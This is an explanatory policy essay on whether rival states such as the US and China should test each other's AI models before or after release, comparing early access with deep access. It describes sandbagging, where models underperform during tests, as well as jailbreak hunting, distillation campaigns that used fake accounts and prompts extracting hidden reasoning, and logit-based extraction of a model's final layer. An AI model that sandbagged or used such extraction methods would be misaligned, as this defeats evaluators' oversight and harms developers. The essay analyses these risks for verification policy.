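# Testing a rival state's AI models before or after public release: what early access costs and what late access can verify

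## What access before and after release means, and who gets it today

Companies that build advanced AI models often let outsiders test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A model is released when the general public or paying customers at large can start to use it. Pre-release access lets an outside evaluator test the model before then, and post-release access lets them test it afterward. Early testing by a private consultancy mainly gives the company time to fix the problems it finds. If the evaluator works for a foreign government, early testing also shows that government what a company abroad can build before the rest of the world knows.

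The US and British governments already test unreleased models with the developers' consent. It would be harder for two rivals, such as the United States and China, to check each other's models under an agreement limiting what AI models can do.

### From training to release

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is produced by a training run, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model (its weights) until it answers well. After the main run, developers usually keep training the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and they save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Once a copy works well enough, the company's own staff can begin to use it, for example to write software. This stage is called internal deployment, and it can last as long as the company likes, whether or not the model is ever released.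 Official documents often call early tests "pre-deployment", which is ambiguous because the company may already be using the model internally before releasing it.

The American company Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 is an example of the later stages. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company first ran its own safety evaluations and had both staff and outsiders attack the model to make it misbehave (red-teaming). Some customers also had early access, and Anthropic published their feedback with the launch.

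Limited release, in which only selected outside organisations get a model, can come before general release or replace it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview and withheld it from everyone else because of its potential for hacking, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In June the company released a later model in two forms, according to its system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block its high-risk abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners.

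Those safeguards matter to anyone who tests a model only after release. Axios reported that when a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A foreign government with an ordinary customer account would therefore have received the weaker model's answers to some of the questions it cared about most. The public had access to the product from 9 June, but only Anthropic and the partners could see the underlying model's full capabilities.

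### What an evaluator does, and what an access deal fixes

An evaluator sets a model tasks and scores the results. In a cybersecurity test, the task might be to find and exploit a flaw in a practice network, or in a biology test, to correct a faulty laboratory procedure. If the model breaks into the network even once, it has the ability, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluator may not have brought it out.

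Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. Evaluators try different prompts, give the model tools such as a code editor, allow it more attempts and pay for more computing time. The results can depend heavily on the budget. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests may lead developers and policymakers to underestimate what models can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Models may also perform below their ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and the AI Security Institute experimented in 2025 with ways to detect it.

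How much an evaluator can elicit depends on the terms the developer offers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed published evaluation reports in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and divided those terms into model access, model information and time. They sort model access by depth into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

| Depth of access | What the evaluator can do | What it adds to the test | What it may expose |
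|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning | Finds plain dangers, though results vary with the evaluator's skill at prompting | Little about how the model works inside |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, and retrain the model on chosen examples | Gives steadier estimates from fewer runs and can bring out abilities that training has suppressed | Clues to the model's size and design |
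| White-box | See and alter the model's internals in full | Can find abilities and hidden behaviour that questioning misses | In the worst case, enough to reconstruct parts of the model |

In this scheme, an evaluator who can only query a model has black-box access, even if that version of the model has no safeguards. Deeper access and a version without safeguards are separate advantages, and an evaluator may have either one alone.

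Information covers what the developer tells the evaluator about the model's training data, safeguards and internal test results, and about how the company will set the model up for users. A developer may share very little. OpenAI gave METR, an American non-profit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is some reassurance but much less informative than seeing those results. A developer could instead hand over full internal test reports and a breakdown of its training data, but rivals could learn a good deal from either.

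Current practice falls furthest short of the written standard in how long evaluators get with a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK institute and Apollo Research, a British evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators generally get days rather than weeks. In that time a team can run tests it already has and catch obvious problems, but it usually cannot design new tests for the model or repeat the ones that went wrong. Longer access requires the developer to assign staff and may delay the release. The model may also change so much in the meantime that the evaluators have tested something different from what the public receives.

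Better access on one of these terms only partly makes up for worse access on another. Deeper access can offset a short test period, because the internal probabilities let an evaluator reach a firm estimate with fewer runs. But extra documents do little for a team with no time to read them, and they can't reveal some hidden behaviours that white-box methods can find. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public information, by January 2026 outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on any closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps to itself. Private arrangements may go further.

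They also judged that developers could contain most of the security risk. A company can keep the weights on its own servers, give evaluators accounts that expire, log what they do and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. These measures suit a private evaluator whom the company can take to court. A non-disclosure agreement is much harder to enforce against a foreign government, and that government's staff keep the know-how they pick up during a test after their accounts expire.

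### Who tests unreleased models today

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work in the United States. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with it in August 2024, as MeriTalk reported, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies.

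NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were unreleased at the time. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that its staff can measure the model's abilities rather than the strength of its refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across the government may take part. What a company shows CAISI can therefore reach people well outside a small testing team, which is acceptable to an American company dealing with its own government but would look very different to a Chinese one.

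The five companies take part voluntarily, and the centre had no permanent standing in law when the new agreements came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In August the Trump administration finalised an order that asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its reports on models, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

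That counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is the main foreign body with early access to American models. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. British testing is voluntary too. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended that arrangement without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). When a member of parliament asked in January which companies besides Google DeepMind had given the institute their newest models early, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain's access also depends on Washington's goodwill, which wavered in the autumn of 2026. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access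 to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of its early tests for the first time. The Trump administration then dropped its objection to such sharing, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart began joint testing in 2024 under a memorandum of understanding. They published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, and a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 in December. So there is a precedent for two governments examining the same unreleased model, but these governments are close allies, and Britain was testing American companies' models alongside American officials.

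### Checking a limit on a rival's models

A capability limit is an agreed ceiling on what an AI model may be able to do, as measured by agreed tests. Suppose two states agreed that no company in either country may have a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. They would have to settle which practice networks count, how many successes in how many attempts would violate the limit, and how hard evaluators may try to get the model to succeed. They would also have to decide when the limit starts to apply. If it applied only to released models, a company could still use a stronger one internally. Applying it to all models would include those in internal use, where outsiders see least.

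Verification means one party checking that another is keeping an agreement. States would want it here because a country whose companies secretly passed the ceiling would gain lead time, the months in which it has a capability its rivals lack, and could use those months to find flaws in the other side's networks. A government that expects its rival to cheat also has little reason to hold back its own companies.

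Governments already try to track one another's models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the agency's testing centre the job of assessing American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. The centre has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model. Because anyone can download the weights, the centre needed no permission from Z.ai or Beijing. In July the AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it behind the leading closed American models at hacking. Such tests cover only what Chinese companies have chosen to release, so they cannot show what those companies are still keeping in-house.

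An inspection deal between rivals therefore raises two questions: what a state gives up by letting a rival test its models before release, and how much of a capability limit the rival can verify without that access. Both depend on the time between a model's first working version and its release. Suppose a model passes the agreed limit on 1 March, and the company uses it internally before releasing it on 1 June. If evaluators start on the day of release and need 20 business days, they will find the breach at the end of June. The detection lag, the time between a model crossing a limit and another state finding out, is then about four months. If evaluators get the model on 1 March, the lag is only about four weeks, but their government also learns whatever else the tests reveal about the model, three months ahead of the public. A week of access just before release, which is closer to what evaluators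 got with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would still leave a lag of three months. If the company never releases the model, evaluators who test only public models will never examine it.

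## The case that access before release costs a state the most

When a government lets a rival test a model three months before release, the rival learns what the model can do three months early, and the government cannot take that knowledge back. If the inspection deal breaks down, the government can expel inspectors, close accounts and stop sending documents, but the foreign officials will still know that the model broke into a well-defended network, and how often. Testing after release gives away much less, because the rival could have learned many of the same things from the public product. On this view, early access is the largest concession a state can make, even if the evaluators never see the model's internals.

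### What a foreign evaluator learns

Black-box access to an unreleased model can go well beyond what a customer later gets. Charnock and colleagues use the term to cover a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the model's raw written reasoning, the option to switch off its safety filters, and checkpoints from several stages of training. An evaluator with all of that can learn much that the public won't know even after launch.

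The simplest thing a rival can learn from early access is that a capability is possible. Developers spend heavily on methods that may never work, and a rival that knows what has worked elsewhere can drop some of its other bets. The cryptography findings of late 2026 show how useful such knowledge can be. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so another country with a strong enough model could find them too, if it knew that the search was worth the computing time. The companies made these findings over several months, and a foreign government testing the same models for cryptographic ability would have had that hint well before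 everyone else.

A hint like that could also make a rival less willing to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mathematically models two states deciding whether to race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the model, confidence that someone can build it encourages both states to race, while moderate doubt makes a pause rational under a wider range of conditions. A test meant to support a limit could therefore weaken it by convincing the rival that the forbidden capability is within reach. The effect would probably be weaker in a real inspection deal, because a ceiling on hacking ability has much lower stakes than the model's race for one enormous prize. After release, anyone can learn that the abilities the product openly shows are achievable. That fact stays secret for abilities that the safeguards block and for models that the company never releases.

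An evaluator also learns how strong the model is and in which areas, including how many practice networks it breaks into, how many attempts that takes and what each attempt costs. From such scores a government can work out which of its own systems the model threatens and which problems the model still can't solve. Release reveals only part of this, and the model's full ability in hacking and biology may stay secret. As the launch of Claude Fable 5 showed, the public may get a weaker model's answers to the most sensitive questions. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on customers' use can also keep outsiders from running enough attempts for a reliable score.

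To reach that ceiling, the evaluator needs good elicitation, and the developer may help by sharing prompts and tools its staff have worked out. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that such techniques are sensitive because they can also improve a system's ordinary performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since put that instruction into their reasoning models. A rival could immediately try a new technique of this kind on its own models. The public would not learn the technique from the release, which doesn't show customers the testers' methods.

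Early access also reveals the likely release date. Evaluators who get a model only days before launch, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, can be fairly sure that the launch is near. If they can also compare checkpoints from different stages of training, they see how fast the model improved, which helps them guess when its successor will arrive and how good it will be. The launch makes the release date public, but the pace of improvement inside the company remains secret.

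Early testers also get a head start on breaking a model's safeguards. By running the same request with the filters on and off, an evaluator can see which dangerous answers the model is able to give and which filter stops them. It can then look for wording that gets past the filter, known as a jailbreak. An allied evaluator reports jailbreaks so that the company can fix them before launch, but a rival government has a reason to report the minor ones and keep the best for itself. After release, anyone can attack the safeguards, and outsiders will find some of the same jailbreaks. But one that the rival had found early and kept secret would work as soon as the model launched, and the company would not know to look for it.

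Finally, the evaluator gains the model's answers, which could help train a rival model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) listed security risks based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They found that being able to ask questions and read the answers is enough for distillation, and they named state-sponsored groups and competitors as the main threats. Their study covers private evaluators, not governments, which have more money and less to fear from a lawsuit.

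Distillation is nonetheless the weakest argument on the list against early access in particular. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to distil its models, which would not have required a testing agreement. A developer can also cap an evaluator's queries well below what a distillation campaign would need. Early access does give a rival more time and better material, since raw reasoning shows the rival's model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Some companies give customers only a summary of that reasoning even after release, and companies may also bar rivals altogether. Anthropic already barred customers in China when, in September 2025, it extended the ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere, according to Senate testimony by Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic official. A Chinese government evaluator with early access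 would therefore get more from Anthropic than any Chinese customer can officially get even after launch.

### Three owners of the secret

A rival's access to an unreleased model can harm companies, states and the people who defend computer systems, but the risk to each ends at a different time.

The company stands to lose sales and share value. A competitor that hears about a strong new model can bring forward its own launch, cut its prices or copy a feature. Officials who know about an upcoming launch could also tell a favoured company at home, or trade on the news. Markets do react to such news. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about the cryptography findings rattled markets. Most of the company's risk ends at launch, when competitors can see the product, so a company thinking only of its sales might accept a foreign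 test in the final week before launch.

The state has more at stake, because a government may be using an unreleased model for hacking or military work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. Chinese officials who tested such a model could prepare their networks for a tool that the United States might be using against them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a government can field a new ability, such as finding software flaws, in "weeks, not years". If that is right, even a short period of secrecy has military value, which can outlast the release if the public version lacks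 the ability.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the same fear more bluntly in 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*: "Imagine if China had built Mythos." He expected that China would have used it to attack the United States. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls on the chips they buy, so it has an interest in describing the danger this way. But a Chinese official could make the same argument about an American model, and neither side would want the other to test its best model early.

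Defenders, the third owner, need time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, the developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic's *2028* puts that month's total at almost 20 times the 2025 monthly average. Each bug was a possible way into someone's computer until the fix went out. The cryptography findings take longer to address. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to safer standards in the first half of 2027, a change they had previously expected to take several years. A hostile government that learned the details during testing could use them until its targets had moved to the safer standards.

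Defenders remain at risk after a model's release until they have installed the fixes. But Chinese hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so early access would help a rival's defenders as well as its attackers. A government could help those defenders by sharing a list of flaws, without letting anyone test the model that found them.

### Putting a number on the head start

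How much a state gives away depends heavily on how early the access comes. Let T be the number of months between the test and the release, and q the probability that the rival would have learned the same thing anyway, from leaks, spying or its own research. The expected head start, H, is then:

H = T(1 − q)

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose evaluators get a model one month before release, when many people already know about it and q is 0.5. The head start is 1 × (1 − 0.5), or half a month. If they get it six months before release, when few people outside the company know about it, q might be 0.2, and the head start would be 6 × (1 − 0.2), or 4.8 months.

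| Illustrative head start, in months | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Access one month before release | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Access six months before release | 3.0 | 4.8 |

In this illustration, testing one month before release instead of six cuts the loss to a sixth for any value of q. Changing q has a smaller effect. A state that has to grant access before release can therefore limit the damage most by granting it shortly before release.

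The formula assumes that the rival either knows the secret from the start or learns it only at release, but leaks often come partway through. If the chance that the rival has found out rises steadily from zero to q over the period, the head start becomes T(1 − q/2), which is 5.4 months in the six-month case and three-quarters of a month in the 30-day case. The simple formula therefore somewhat understates the loss.

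Each kind of secret also has its own q and its own T. The release date leaks easily, for example, but the weak points of a safeguard may not. If release leaves a secret hidden, such as the model's maximum capability without its filters, the advantage lasts until a leak, a patch or the rival's own research ends it. Limiting tests to the last 30 days before release does little to protect such secrets, and a rival who got the unfiltered version after release would learn them too. The formula measures the loss due to timing, so it fits best where release makes the secret public.

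A few months can matter a great deal in AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. Anthropic's *2028* estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. If so, a head start of 4.8 months could use up much of the American lead. But a rival that learns that something works may still be unable to build it, and might gain little from the knowledge without enough chips.

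In a mutual deal, the leading country would give away more new information. The country that is behind would reveal how far behind it is and in what areas, which the leader could use to decide which chips to withhold. Beijing might find that as unwelcome as Washington would find losing its lead.

A state that allows testing before release gives up some of its head start in exchange for a shorter detection lag. In the earlier example of a model that crosses the limit on 1 March and comes out on 1 June, early testing shortens the lag by three months but, with q at 0.2, gives away 2.4 months of head start. The state loses that head start on every model it submits, including those that stay under the limit. In return it can test the rival's models early, but if the rival is also keeping to the limit, the only benefit is reassurance.

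That reassurance may be very valuable. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which China and the United States can cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show why early information matters for cooperation. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Going faster than safety research raises the chance of a disaster that would ruin both companies. They can agree to move at speed g, but each sees the other's progress only when a model comes out, after a lag of L months. A company that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. If safety research moves at half of full speed and the lag is six months, that lead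 is three months of full-speed work.

The longer the lag, the more tempting it is to cheat, so Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their progress before release. This is the best theoretical reason for accepting the disadvantages of early access. But their model leaves out the disadvantage described above, because a company's top speed is fixed and seeing a rival's progress never helps it go faster. Earlier information also makes a difference only when the risk of disaster is in a middle range. When the risk is low enough, the companies race however short the lag, and when it is high enough, they can sustain restraint however long the lag. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies seeking profit, though they think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

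### Whether announcements and leaks have already given the secret away

AI companies often announce their progress, and their staff talk. If a rival already knows most of what a test would show, q is close to 1 and the state loses almost nothing by granting early access. The reaction to Mythos Preview supports this objection. After Anthropic announced the model, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". The analyst could draw that conclusion without testing the model because Anthropic had revealed that the capability existed when it announced the limited release.

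Announcements reveal much less detail than access to the model does. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptography weaknesses first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. When they announced the weaknesses, they named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they would not publish their methods. A foreign reader of their statement knows that weaknesses exist but not where to look, while an evaluator with the unreleased model could have asked it where they were.

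Rivals also have good reason to doubt each other's announcements. A company may exaggerate a result to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation, and a foreign government cannot easily tell which. Its own test would show it. A test adds less to what an ally knows, because an ally can often just ask for the details. Between rivals, the objection is strongest for the existence of a capability and the approximate launch date, where q may well be high. It is much weaker for the model's maximum capability, the gaps in its safeguards and the methods behind its results.

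### Whether a promise of confidentiality would hold

Between allies, confidentiality works partly because the evaluator wants to be invited back. A company that distrusts Britain's AI Security Institute can leave it out of the next round, as Anthropic reportedly did in the autumn of 2026. Britain has little to gain from misusing what it learns, because it would lose access it values and annoy its closest ally.

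A rival government would have much more to gain from misusing early access, and it would be hard to catch. Confidentiality agreements mainly forbid passing information on, but a rival could do most of the damage without publishing anything. Its officials could warn their own network defenders, advise a company at home to pursue a method that works, or save a jailbreak for later. None of this would have to leave a public trace. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts any unauthorised access as a leak, whether or not the information becomes public. Even if the state that gave access found out, it could do little more than refuse the next test, and the rival would already have a head start.

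Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may carry know-how from one company to another without meaning to. A government evaluator who tests foreign models and advises domestic developers soon after could do the same.

Officials on both sides would expect misuse, because governments already value AI contacts as a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials support safety talks with Beijing partly because the talks offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Tests of unreleased models would offer far more insight than talks do. The political climate would add to the suspicion. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, amid accusations of AI theft, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite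 trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Each country sees the other as the problem on AI safety, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluating models than on developing verification methods or writing shared safety standards. One reason is that joint testing may require giving the other side privileged access to the models. They don't advise against joint testing, and they cite the Open Skies Treaty as a case in which countries that distrusted each other accepted inspection. Members let foreign aircraft fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Because the treaty limited what visitors could see, the inspected country did not have to trust them to keep it secret. No such limit applies to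 an evaluator who can ask an unreleased model any question.

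## The case that depth of access costs more than timing

A deal on AI models could follow the Open Skies Treaty by strictly limiting what evaluators may do to a model and worrying less about when they do it. Early knowledge of a new ability loses its value at launch, but a copy of the model, or knowledge of how the company trained it, can help a rival long afterwards. An evaluator who can examine the internals of a closed model that has been on sale for six months may therefore do more harm than one who can only send prompts to a model due out next week.

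Charnock et al. and Hurel et al. both rank the security risks of outside testing mainly by depth of access. Neither directly compares depth with timing, so this section's argument goes a step beyond their work.

### What each depth exposes

Black-box access mostly shows what a model can do, while grey-box access begins to show how the company built it. The best-documented example is access to log-probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities.

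Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that these numbers give away a model's width, the count of internal values it uses to represent each token. Call the width h. In its last step the model multiplies those h values by a fixed table, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × (the h internal values)

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h is usually a few thousand, so the long lists of scores can vary in only h independent ways, however many prompts an attacker tries. To find h, the attacker collects lists for random prompts and counts how many are independent. With Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each new prompt and stopped at 2,048, the model's true width. The same lists also give W, apart from a change of coordinates.

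Commercial services returned log-probabilities for only the few likeliest tokens, but they let customers add a bonus to the score of any token. By using the bonus to push each token into the top few, researchers could work out the log-probabilities of all of them. They extracted the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its full final layer would cost less than $2,000. One layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run a copy. But width tends to go with total size, which OpenAI had refused to publish for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

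OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them, but other providers still return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that, in a check of OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, 164 of the 710 services that responded (23%) returned log-probabilities.

Attackers also need less information from a service than they did in 2024. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) sets out methods for estimating a model's width, number of layers and total size when the service gives only the probability of the token it chose. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, needed no probabilities. They exploited the tiny rounding errors that occur when a server adds a customer's bonus to a token's score, and recovered a pair of scores in at most 52 queries.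 They also reconstructed the final layer of a small model from the chosen tokens alone, again apart from a change of coordinates. They worked on public models, and the leading commercial ones may be harder. If the method carries over, customers will be able to learn a released model's dimensions wherever the service lets them add bonuses, so the risk of revealing width is a poor reason to fear deep access.

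Fine-tuning, which means retraining a copy of the model on chosen examples, gives the evaluator more useful information because it shows which examples undo the model's training to refuse and what the model can do without it. Charnock and colleagues warn that if the datasets and bypass methods from such work leaked, they could help people misuse the model. Some companies already sell fine-tuning to customers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud, so the extra exposure comes mainly from fine-tuning without the company's filters.

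Safety classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that screen requests and answers. A customer learns only that a request failed, but a grey-box evaluator can see how the classifier responded to each prompt, and a white-box evaluator can test the classifier apart from the model. Either evaluator could find jailbreaks much faster than a customer. That knowledge stays useful until the company retrains the classifier, and it may carry over to the next model if it uses the same classifier.

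The most lasting secrets are the weights and the training recipe. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access contributes to each kind of harm. For theft, they rated access to the model's internals high, because someone with the weights can copy the model exactly, and asking the model questions medium, because of distillation. For what they call capability reconstruction, in which a rival learns enough about the process to build a similar model, they rated access to training data and methods high and asking questions low.

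The group judged the ability to alter a model's internals the riskiest, since an intruder could plant hidden behaviour or remove safety controls. The danger is smaller if the evaluator works on a separate copy that never returns to the product. The ratings are expert judgements, which the group calls indicative, and they don't change with the model's release date. Google supported the project.

A leak of weights also cannot be undone. In 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But most evaluators would never hold the weights, since the model can stay on the company's servers. Secure hardware might protect the weights further.

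### What rivals already take from released models

The case against early access assumes that testing after release gives a rival little that it could not get as a customer, but rivals already get a great deal as customers, even where the company bars them. According to Lawfare, in February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation campaigns against their models, and Google cited one that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000).

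The later counts are much larger. Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts since April, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. By September the company had traced further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives totals for five of them:

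| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two used less direct routes. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to American models, probably to collect users' conversations with them.

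A rival can quickly use a released model's answers. About six weeks after Fable 5's release, the Trump administration was accusing Moonshot of using distillation to copy the model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), writing that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Fable 5 and that distillation makes development much faster and cheaper.

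These accounts come from parties with an interest in the matter. Anthropic presents distillation as a reason for the tighter chip controls it wants. It counted exchanges, which don't show how much the copying improved the Chinese models. Its own experiments found large gains from fewer exchanges, but the report gives no figures for those gains. The agencies made at least one dating error. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train two models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and one of the two models trained this way had appeared early that year.

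Chinese commentators reject the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, called distillation a widely used industry technique and the charges an attempt to hold China back. Distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate when a company has permission. Tian's reply does not settle whether Chinese companies used fake accounts, and Anthropic named SenseTime itself three months later.

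Even if the true figures are much lower, release does not end a developer's losses. Months of answers from a public model may help a competitor more than a few days with an unreleased one. Early access also saves a distiller little time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A foreign government that tests a released model through an ordinary account adds almost nothing to what its companies are already taking.

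### What deep access would add after release

Distillers' methods also show what a release leaves hidden. Claude's customers see only a summary of the model's reasoning, along with a reference code that the server uses to find the full text later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning in new sessions. Another developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

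Official evaluators given "black-box access" might still receive the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. An inspection deal that allowed only black-box access would therefore also have to say which version of the model they get.

Z.ai's experience shows how valuable a model without safeguards would be to a rival developer. Before it released GLM 5.3, the company tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. An evaluator checking a limit on hacking would want the version of a model without safeguards, which Z.ai couldn't reach. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations, so a company can keep a strong model out of distillers' reach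 by limiting who can use it.

Grey-box access would add the probabilities behind each answer. These are richer training material than the text because they show how likely the model was to choose each alternative. A cap on queries would limit the damage, but it would have to be low. The smallest campaigns that companies reported in February involved only 100,000 and 150,000 queries, and a rival with raw reasoning and probabilities might need fewer. White-box access would add the model's internal workings, and full disclosure of the training data would reveal much of how the model was made. Customers can't buy any of this information, so releasing a closed model does little to reduce the information's value.

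### Weighing timing against depth

The table assumes a closed model. It treats a test as deep if the evaluator gets internal data, retrains the model or handles its weights.

| | Black-box access | Grey-box or white-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Reveals what the model can do, how well, and roughly when it will launch. Most of this loses its value at launch, but abilities that the safeguards will hide from customers stay secret for longer. | Reveals all of that and also the design, the weak points of the classifiers and, at worst, the weights. News of abilities goes stale at launch, while the rest stays useful until the company changes it or the rival catches up. |
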